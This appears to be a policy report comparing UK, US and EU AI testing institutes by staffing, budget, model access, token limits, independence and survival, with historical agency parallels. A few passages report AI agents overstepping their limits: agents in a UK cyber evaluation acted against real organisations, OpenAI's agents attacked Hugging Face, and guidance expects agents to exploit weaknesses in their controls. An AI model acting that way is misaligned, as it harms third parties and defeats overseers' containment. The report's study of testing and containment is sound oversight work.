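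| Computing power | Processor time, and how much text a model may process per task | Methods described in published evaluations | A supercomputer the testers seldom use |
| Depth of access | Public version, early version or version with safeguards removed | Developers' safety reports, published evaluations | "Access" to the finished product only |
| Time allowed | Days between receiving a model and its release | Joint reports, government orders | Publication dates |
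| Published output | Evaluations of named models, software, research on methods | Publication lists | Counting a blog post the same as a year-long study |
| Independence | Who can dismiss the head, withhold money or models, or block a report | Founding laws, agreements, hearings | Formal rules that officials ignore |
| Effect on decisions | Repairs, delays or restrictions linked to a test | Developers' safety reports, government orders | Repairs already under way |

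The depth of government testers' access varies even within their relationship with one company. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received models at several stages of development, non-public configurations and internal security information, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The researchers also worked with early safeguards, and their findings led the company to change its defences.

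Testers with deep access to a model also need to contain it. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gives models access to the open internet and disables some safety filters. In July 2026 its security team found that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. An institute therefore needs security staff as well as evaluators, although the table doesn't count security staff as technical staff.

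The time allowed for a test is the hardest measure to observe, because developers and governments rarely publish the date testers receive a model. President Trump's June 2026 order provides for voluntary government vetting for up to a month before release, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), so a developer can offer less time.

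More money can also make a body less independent. The Institute for Progress supports a bill to create a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could help pay for NIST's work, including the AI centre's. This would increase the centre's capacity, but it would also give developers that contributed a new way to put pressure on their examiner.

### Published frameworks

Researchers have compared the institutes before, mostly by purpose and form. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) grouped the British, American and Japanese bodies together because all three were technical government institutions with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI. Their work centred on safety evaluations. The paper then compared this group with bodies in the EU, Canada, France and Singapore. Its framework helps to decide which bodies belong in a comparison,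 but a body can fit the framework and still lack the staff to run a test.

A table in the Center for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* lists start dates, functions, partners and funding. It dates the French body to July 2024 because it counts an AI evaluation centre run by Inria and LNE. INESIA, the national institute, followed six months later. The table also marks French funding as unclear, and it remains so. A list of partners is a poor substitute for funding figures, since joint work takes up staff time, as CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* warned.

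*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) comes closest to a maturity rating, assessing several governance bodies on six dimensions. For example, it rates UK AISI "adequate" on subsidiarity, meaning roughly that capacity is spread across different levels and countries, partly because anyone can use Inspect. The paper also notes that access is hard to measure from outside, because nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a company refuses to let UK AISI test a model before release. The number of known refusals is therefore a minimum.

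These frameworks cover how a body is set up and how well it fits into a wider system. The eight measures are narrower and cover whether the body could test the next frontier model well and get its results acted on.

### Why the British budget is both six and eight times larger

Transformer's July 2026 ratio of almost six includes the American centre's modernization loan, while the Associated Press's November ratio of about eight excludes it. Recalculating Transformer's ratio without the loan would show whether the loan explains the whole difference.

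UK AISI had £66 million a year, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. That is 8.8 times the $10 million that Congress provided. Adding $5 million for one year's share of the loan raises the American figure to $15 million and lowers the ratio to 5.9.

The loan makes the American budget 50% larger, which would reduce a ratio of exactly eight to 5.3. This slightly more than accounts for the gap between eight and almost six, and the difference is small enough to come from rounding or a different exchange rate.

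Both figures were reasonable when published. The loan covered fiscal 2025 and 2026, so it still counted in July but had run out by November. Britain's relative advantage grew in the meantime because American funding fell by a third.

Neither ratio includes UK AISI's priority access to government supercomputers or the help that the American centre gets from other agencies. The Institute for Progress also calculated that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the national budget. That figure is some indication of political priorities, but testing a model does not cost more in a country with a larger budget.

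### The Institute for Progress cost model

In May 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated what the American centre, then called CAISI, would need. A "limited" version costing $26 million a year would run basic evaluations of American and foreign models and draft basic standards. An "equipped" version costing $84 million could carry out all the tasks the administration had given it, test more often and work closely with the intelligence agencies.

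The model starts with about $350,000 per employee, or 1.8 times the top ordinary federal salary in 2025, and adds 10% for other overheads. Contracts and grants add 10% of that subtotal, and computing power adds 8%. Working backwards from the two totals gives this breakdown.

| Item | Limited centre | Equipped centre |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | $20.0 million | $64.7 million |
| Other overheads | $2.0 million | $6.5 million |
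| Contracts and grants | $2.2 million | $7.1 million |
| Computing power | $1.8 million | $5.7 million |
| Total | $26.0 million | $84.0 million |
| Number of staff this implies | about 57 | about 184 |

The think tank divides the equipped centre's work into four areas. Developing evaluations and standards would cost $24.6 million, monitoring AI and running the tests $13.7 million, sharing results and working with industry $10.2 million, and bringing experts into government $3.5 million. The total is $52 million. If that covers only technical and policy staff, adding one support employee for every six and applying the percentages above brings it to about $79 million. The published assumptions therefore account for most, but not all, of the $84 million.

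The think tank acknowledges that using one salary for everybody overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. It also acknowledges that the model may count some overheads twice, because the 1.8 multiplier comes from NIST's ratio of internal operating costs to salaries and the model adds the 10% on top.

The think tank's assumption that evaluations will run "for many years before needing major updates" is more doubtful. It implies that the centre could hire many engineers at first and later give them other work. METR's enlarged set of tasks became too easy for the newest models within about four months, and UK AISI had a similar experience with its cyber tests, although some biology tests may last for many years. If engineers have to keep replacing the tests, the cost of employing them will be permanent.

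The administration's request of $27 million for fiscal 2027 would pay for the limited centre, but officials prepared it before Anthropic released Mythos Preview. According to Transformer, a House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would provide no more than $20 million, the ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. At the cost model's rates, $20 million would support about 44 people.

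### Who could test Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but decided not to release it to the public, largely because of its hacking ability. Instead, it gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix weaknesses in important software. Every government body had a reason to want the model at the same time, so its arrival is a good test of what each could do.

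Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report on the model, stated that government organisations were among the outside testers. They examined cyber attacks, loss of control, weapons and harmful manipulation, and Anthropic considered their results in its risk assessment. The report did not name the organisations or say how long they had to test the model. Anthropic's own staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement.

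UK AISI published its findings on 13 April, six days after the announcement, according to its blog feed (AISI, 2026). It probably had the model before 7 April, but the date its access began is not public. Its tests included "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

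The institute also tested models on its simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. The testers cautioned that their networks had no active defenders and that setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the results do not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

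A month later, UK AISI tested a newer version of the model. It finished the corporate attack in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, one of the institute's hardest tests, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Cooling Tower had been unsolved a month earlier.

The American centre also seems to have had early access. Reuters' *Federal agencies skirt Trump’s Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026) cited a Politico report of 14 April that CAISI was testing the model's hacking ability despite President Trump's ban on working with Anthropic. Reuters could not confirm the report. The Miami Herald reported that Anthropic had held talks with staff from CAISI and CISA.

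CAISI has not published an evaluation of Mythos Preview. The order to stop publishing came in June, so it cannot explain why nothing on the model appeared in April and May, when the centre published its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI may have reported privately, or Anthropic's terms may have prevented publication.

Access differed even within the American government. The NSA was using Mythos Preview by 21 April, but CISA did not have it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In June a US official told the Associated Press that intelligence agencies had worked with Anthropic to test highly secure government systems, and that the model had found vulnerabilities within hours. Senator Mark Warner had claimed that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The official said that finding the weaknesses did not mean the model could have exploited them in that time. Outsiders cannot check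 either account because no evaluation has been published.

The EU waited much longer. On 1 June the Commission was still discussing possible access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as reported in CNA's *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access*. Anthropic had proposed this in late May, but the two sides then argued over what ENISA would be allowed to do, and the American export restrictions caused further delay. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, a later model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

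The EU waited about five months for access to Mythos 5 after the announcement of Mythos Preview, the period used in BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) gave three months, counting from the release of Mythos 5 to selected partners.

| Body | Access | Tests | Published result |
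|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Mythos Preview, by 13 April at the latest | Hacking challenges and two simulated networks | 13 April, after 6 days |
| CAISI | Mythos Preview, reportedly by 14 April | Reportedly hacking ability | None known |
| EU AI Office | None confirmed | None known | None known |
| ENISA | Mythos 5, by 10 September | Under way in September | None known |

In April, the AI Office could not compel a developer to provide a model because its powers did not take effect until August. Its roughly 40 safety specialists had no confirmed access of their own to Mythos Preview.

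UK AISI did best at telling the public what the model could do. But Anthropic said it limited the release because of findings from its own tests. The government testers may have reinforced that decision, though nobody has shown that they changed it.

### The cost of an informative test

UK AISI let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt at the simulated attacks. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. A larger allowance gives an agent more room to plan, try different approaches and correct mistakes.

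According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), AISI warned in a briefing dated 3 July 2026 that lower-budget tests can make a model seem less dangerous than it is. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated that the best models could complete cyber tasks about two hours long with 80% reliability when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks about 14 hours long when given 50 million.

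No model finished the 32-step attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester with a limit of 10 million would have reported that Mythos Preview could not do it. Small limits affect the longest tasks most, because agents need more tokens for tasks that take a person longer. They also distort comparisons over time, because newer models make better use of a large token limit. For models released in the previous year, the trend in cyber ability was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

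Giving a model a larger allowance does not always help. On a set of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its usual allowance. A larger allowance seems to help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program it has written.

The price of Mythos Preview gives an idea of what testing costs. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic funded Project Glasswing members' access with $100 million in credits, priced at $25 per million tokens the model read and $125 per million it wrote. At those prices, an attempt that uses 100 million tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on the mix of tokens read and written. Ten attempts at one simulation with one version of one model would cost $25,000 to $125,000.

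The limited centre's computing allowance of $1.8 million would pay for between 14 and 72 such sets of ten attempts a year. That might be enough if developers gave the centre free use of their models, but it would leave little money for repeating tests on every new version. The Institute for Progress ties computing costs to staff size, whereas the British results suggest these costs depend more on the number of models and the length of the tasks. A test that would take a person a week can require billions of tokens.

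UK AISI is trying to predict how models will perform with high token limits from runs with lower ones. Until that works, evaluators should state their token limits, and a low score from a test with a low limit should not reassure anybody.

### Scores for the UK, US and EU bodies

The scores below describe the three bodies in early December 2026. A 2 means the body appears to have what it needs to test a new frontier model thoroughly or, for the last three measures, that its record is strong. A 1 means a serious gap, and a 0 means the evidence shows almost no capacity or record. A blank means too little is known.

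| Measure | UK AISI | US CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 2 | | 1 |
| Yearly budget | 2 | 1 | |
| Computing power | 2 | | |
| Depth of access | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Time allowed | | | |
| Published output | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Independence | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Effect on decisions | 1 | | 0 |

According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI's pre-release tests, even though UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before that model's release days earlier. Britain therefore loses a point for access. It scores 1 for independence because UK AISI depends on companies' goodwill. UK AISI's tests have led developers to repair safeguards, but none is known to have stopped or delayed a release.

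The American centre gets 2 for access because it has agreements with five major developers, which often supply models with fewer safeguards. It gets 0 for independence because the White House removed a director after four days and can block the centre's publications, though there is no evidence that anyone has altered a finding. The score for effect on decisions is blank because the centre may have persuaded companies to fix problems privately, although it had little visible influence on the restrictions in June.

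The AI Office gets 1 for access because it can now demand a model but has not announced doing so. ENISA's access to Mythos 5 helps the EU but does not give the office access. The office's budget entry is blank because its €46.5 million also pays for work unrelated to testing, and nobody has published the share that goes to evaluations.

Adding up the columns would be misleading because it would count every blank as a zero, giving the most secretive body a lower total just because outsiders know less about it. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that UK AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. UK AISI does score higher on money and published work, but the American centre has better access to the models.

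## Which bodies lasted, and why

A public body can keep its name and offices after losing the people, money or authority that made it useful. The table therefore separately shows the state of the organisation, its staff, its budget, its mandate (the tasks it may or must carry out) and its influence on decisions for the British, American and European bodies in early December 2026.

| | UK AISI | US CAISSI | EU AI Office |
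|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Survived two changes of prime minister and a move to the Cabinet Office | Survived a change of president and two new names | Remains part of the Commission |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff, though several early leaders have left | Small, with recent departures and no open posts in September | Over 140, with about 40 more posts planned |
| Budget | £66 million a year, with another £120 million promised | $10 million a year, now without the loan | Depends on the EU's yearly budget |
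| Mandate | Largely intact, without bias | Rewritten in 2025; no new model assessments in public | Fixed by the AI Act and widened in 2026 |
| Influence | Strong with the prime minister, weaker with foreign developers | Little visible effect on the June restrictions | Not yet clear |

The American centre has survived, but its influence has declined. In July 2026 Transformer judged that the centre was not under threat but that the administration had sidelined it. By November it had lost staff, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

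The centre still helps to write guidance. On 16 October, it published ten practices, with the NSA and CISA, for handling incidents in which AI agents take significant actions without being told to. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* called this the government's first such advice on the risks of AI agents. The guidance tells developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in their controls.

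### The TSA, the CFPB and CISA after their launches

The TSA was still screening passengers 25 years after the law that created it, although two Republican senators proposed abolishing it in 2025. But it struggled to keep its screeners. The DHS inspector general found that the agency hired more than 19,300 screeners in fiscal 2016 and 2017 and lost more than 15,500, so about four out of five new hires replaced someone who had left.

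Low pay was an important cause of turnover at the TSA. The agency's freedom to set screeners' pay helped it hire quickly in 2002, but it also left most screeners earning less than comparable federal employees for two decades. Turnover fell after Congress funded a large pay rise in 2023. The TSA's special status also left screeners' union rights vulnerable. The Trump administration cancelled their collective bargaining agreement in March 2025, and a federal judge temporarily restored it in June.

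The CFPB had more legal protection than any other body in this comparison. Its founding law gave it duties that only Congress could remove, and its money came from the Federal Reserve. The Supreme Court upheld that funding 7–2 in May 2024. Nine months later, the Trump administration halted most of the bureau's work without changing the law.

Russell Vought, the White House budget director, became the bureau's acting head in February 2025. He closed its headquarters, ordered staff to stop work and told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. In April the bureau sent dismissal notices to almost 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees.

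The employees' union and consumer groups sued, and District Judge Amy Berman Jackson blocked the dismissals. In August a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the administration. In December the full court set that ruling aside and agreed to rehear the case in 2026.

Congress had meanwhile lowered the limit on the bureau's funding from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. Late in 2025 the administration argued that the Reserve was making losses and so had no earnings it could legally use to fund the bureau. Jackson rejected this argument on 30 December, and Vought requested $145 million in January 2026.

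These rulings did more to protect the employees' jobs than the bureau's work. In 2025 the bureau planned to halve its inspections, and it dropped many lawsuits, including a new case against Capital One, the bank targeted in its first enforcement action in 2012.

CISA had about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 and about 2,400 at the end. Some took offers to resign or retire early, and the government dismissed or transferred others. The agency also halted its work on election security that year. Neither the staff losses nor the halt required a change to CISA's founding law. President Trump had been hostile to part of the agency's work since November 2020, when he dismissed its director, Christopher Krebs, for defending the security of that year's election.

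Politicians still want to give CISA new tasks. In November 2026 House Republicans introduced bills under which the agency would help other agencies control the AI agents on their networks and house a board to investigate major cyber incidents. One of the bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, would create a pilot programme to recruit AI specialists from universities, national laboratories and companies. The programme would add expertise at an agency that had lost almost 30% of its workforce in a year.

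### The temporary bodies

Vannevar Bush wanted his wartime research office to end with the war. The Radiation Laboratory closed on 31 December 1945, when its radar work no longer had a military deadline, and the office closed two years later. Before leaving the laboratory, its scientists recorded what they had learned in a 28-volume series of technical books. Some of them stayed at MIT in a new electronics laboratory, which also received equipment from the Radiation Laboratory.

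The office's methods lasted much longer than the office did. The armed forces continued to pay universities for research under contract, and the National Science Foundation, which Congress created in 1950, gave universities grants. A body can therefore have a lasting influence after it closes if somebody has written down its methods and another organisation wants to use them.

The OPA had a less orderly end. Its authority to control prices expired on 30 June 1946, after President Harry Truman vetoed an extension he considered too weak. Congress restored some of that authority in July. Manufacturers campaigned against the controls, farmers held back cattle, and by November Truman had lifted most of the remaining limits. Consumer prices rose about 18% during 1946. The office had closed by mid-1947, and when the Korean War brought price controls back in 1951, the government had to set up a new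 agency.

Kate Bingham's temporary appointment as chair of the Vaccine Taskforce ended at the end of 2020. In October 2022 the government divided up the taskforce's remaining work. The UK Health Security Agency took over the supply of COVID-19 vaccines, and the Office for Life Sciences took over much of the rest. The government had already sold the vaccine manufacturing centre, whose expansion the taskforce had supported, to the American company Catalent.

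Bingham complained publicly that Britain was losing the industrial expertise she had brought into government. The contracts and some officials moved to the new organisations, but the secondees and industry specialists had other careers to return to. Still, the taskforce had completed its main job, so its closure was not in itself a failure.

### Testing the explanations

Six features might help a public body last. The table applies them to the nine bodies whose fate is clearest. The entries are judgments. For bodies that didn't regulate anyone, "industry support" means support from the companies and institutions they worked with.

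| Body | Founding statute | Protected funding | Inherited career staff | Visible public service | Industry support | Close to one leader | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSA | Yes | Partly | Few | Yes | Partly | No | Permanent |
| CFPB | Yes | Yes | Some | Partly | No | No | Survives, much weaker |
| CISA | Yes | No | Nearly all | No | Mostly | No | Survives with fewer staff |
| Wartime research office | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Closed as planned |
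| OPA | Yes, temporary | No | Few | Yes | No | Partly | Closed after the war |
| Vaccine Taskforce | No | No | Some | Yes | Yes | Yes | Divided up |
| UK AISI | No | No | Few | No | Mostly | Yes | Larger than ever |
| US CAISSI | No | No | Some | No | Mostly | No | Survives with little influence |
| EU AI Office | Partly | No | Many | No | Mixed | No | Growing slowly |

A founding statute seems to protect a body's existence but not much else. The TSA, the CFPB and CISA all survived presidents who disliked something about them. But the CFPB and CISA lost much of their capacity, because the president chooses the people who run them.

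Because Congress had imposed duties on the CFPB by law, its defenders could argue in court that 200 people could not carry them out. Nobody could make that argument for the American AI centre, because no law requires it to test a model.

The effect of protected funding is hard to assess because there is only one clear case, the CFPB. Funding from the Federal Reserve protected the bureau from a hostile Congress for years, but not from an acting director who requested no money. UK AISI has received more money without this protection.

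A later government can still shrink a body that started with inherited staff. CISA inherited nearly its whole workforce and still had one of the largest staff losses.

A visible service protects an agency better, at least when people suffer quickly if it stops. During the government shutdown of January 2019, one in ten airport screeners was absent on a single day, and some airports closed checkpoints, which travellers noticed immediately. Few people would know if an AI testing body cancelled a model evaluation. The order to stop publishing made the American centre's work even less visible. But visibility also made the OPA a target, because shoppers blamed it for empty shelves.

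Opposition from the affected industry hurt agencies more than its support helped them. Banks fought the CFPB, and manufacturers fought the OPA. CISA lost staff despite its good relations with many companies, and the taskforce was broken up even though vaccine makers supported it.

AI companies have so far been friendlier to their testers. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press. But OpenAI and Anthropic also promote testing by independent firms, whose access they can limit and whose services they can end. A company could prefer such firms for that reason even if it sincerely supports a government institute. Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked what role independent testing leaves for government testing.

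Being close to a leader helps a body while that leader is in office. The government divided the Vaccine Taskforce the month after Boris Johnson left Downing Street, although the end of the emergency is the more likely reason. UK AISI was close to Rishi Sunak but later had the support of Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham.

UK AISI has faced an easier test of survival than the CFPB. Labour fought the 2024 election on a promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI models, so it had no reason to close a body that tested them. No prime minister has wanted to shrink UK AISI, whereas an acting director of the CFPB tried to dismiss almost nine tenths of its staff. The institute's growth shows that a body can do well without a statute under friendly governments, but not how the institute would do under a hostile one.

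Whether a body lasted probably also depended on whether its original problem continued, which none of the six features captures. Victory and mass vaccination removed much of the need for the temporary bodies, while AI models became more capable and the institutes' warnings more urgent. This may explain UK AISI's growth better than any detail of its design. But a growing problem does not guarantee more funding, since the American centre faced the same models on $10 million a year.

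The sample is too small to measure how much each feature matters. The three American agencies and the AI centre all faced the same administration in 2025, so their outcomes are not independent.

### The bills to make the American centre permanent

Representative Jay Obernolte wants to give the centre a legal basis so that it no longer depends on each new administration. At a hearing in January 2026, he called it "unhealthy" for every administration to "spin up a brand-new agency", MeriTalk reported. Kratsios, the White House science director, agreed that Congress should write the centre into law but wanted it to concentrate on standards, so a statute could preserve the centre while changing what it does.

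In June Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. They then split it into 11 bills, because up to eight House committees would have had to consider the full draft.

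H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, is the bill that covers the centre. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) records that Obernolte introduced it on 18 June and that the House science committee approved it a week later. The vote was unanimous, according to Roll Call. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The amended text from the House Science Committee (2026) requires the centre to be established within 60 days of the bill becoming law.

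Obernolte thinks $20 million is far too little. In July he told Kratsios that the need was "closer to $100 million a year", FedScoop reported. He withdrew an amendment for that amount, which Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, a limit that could matter as much to a testing body as its funding.

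An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The $20 million is also less than the $27 million the administration requested for 2027. If costs rose by 3% a year, $20 million in 2032 would buy about 14% less than in 2027.

The bill also would not necessarily make the centre permanent. According to PRIA, a service that summarises legislation, the section establishing the centre would expire five years after the bill became law. If the bill became law in December 2026, the section would expire in December 2031, about nine months before the end of the last fiscal year for which the bill authorises money.

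Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that $20 million would let the centre do roughly what it does now, a little better. The legal basis might help more than the money, because recruits would have less reason to fear that the next president will close the centre. The bill also orders a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the departments of Energy, State or War, partly because the Commerce Department's main task is to promote economic growth, which could conflict with safety.

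The Senate has its own bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act. Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced it on 26 February, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. It would give the centre a legal basis and make it easier for federal agencies to hire AI experts. An earlier version passed its Senate committee in 2024 but got no further.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would regulate developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that developers' duties would depend on their size and include independent audits and reports of serious incidents. Under the June draft, the centre would have licensed the auditors, giving it a regular role even if companies stopped offering it their models.

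After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act and pressed for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The bill was still changing in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Trahan was reworking it and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules, and would add audits for companies that use AI to build new models with little human involvement.

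| Measure | What it would do for the centre | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | Legal basis and up to $20 million a year | House committee approved it on 25 June; no House vote by 17 September |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Legal basis | Senators introduced it on 26 February |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits and incident reports that could support its work | Trahan was revising it on 1 December |
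| Fiscal 2027 request | $27 million for one year | Congress had not agreed overall spending levels in late November |

Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped to combine the 11 bills for a House vote in December. He had little time, because any bill not enacted before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats won both chambers in November and may approve more money, since Lofgren already favoured the larger sum. They would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

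### The budget request for 2027

The administration's request for the centre came with proposed cuts to NIST, the agency that houses it. The administration proposed $854 million for NIST, down from $1.85 billion in fiscal 2026, according to Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *House panel reins in Trump's proposed cuts to science funding*. That is a cut of 54%, or about 28% excluding the $662 million of the 2026 total that went to projects chosen by individual members of Congress.

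The House proposed $1.3 billion, including $275 million for such projects, which would be a cut of about 14% on the same basis. SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027* reported that the House Appropriations Committee approved the bill in May with no Democratic votes.

Cuts to NIST would also affect the centre. The Institute for Progress suggested that if Congress failed to increase the centre's funding, NIST could transfer money from its research account of about $1.1 billion, roughly 70% of which is flexible. After cuts, NIST would have less money to spare, and its laboratory heads would have more reason to resist the transfer.

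The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five spending bills for fiscal 2027 on 12 November. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81 billion in regular spending for the departments and agencies it covers, including NIST. The $27 million for the centre would be about 0.03% of that, so the country can afford it.

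Time was the more immediate problem. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* appeared alongside reports that Congress still had to settle its overall totals and that the White House was seeking exemptions in the next stopgap law. Such laws normally let agencies spend at the previous year's rate, which for the centre means $10 million a year, even though both parties say it needs more.

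### A legal basis for the British institute

In November 2024 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate to make the companies' voluntary testing commitments binding and to turn the British institute into an arm's-length body, a public organisation that ministers fund but do not run from day to day. The government then postponed the bill, and in early December 2026 the institute still had no founding law.

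That summer, Burnham could move the institute from one department to another without a vote in Parliament. A later prime minister could merge it with another unit or close it in the same way.

As part of the Cabinet Office, the institute can warn the prime minister directly and use his support when it negotiates with developers. Making it an arm's-length body would protect it better from a hostile minister but could make it harder to get a friendly one's attention. Parliament could reduce this problem by leaving the institute in the Cabinet Office and giving it a few duties in law, such as testing the most capable models and reporting to Parliament each year. As the CFPB's employees found, such duties are sometimes the main thing a court can enforce.
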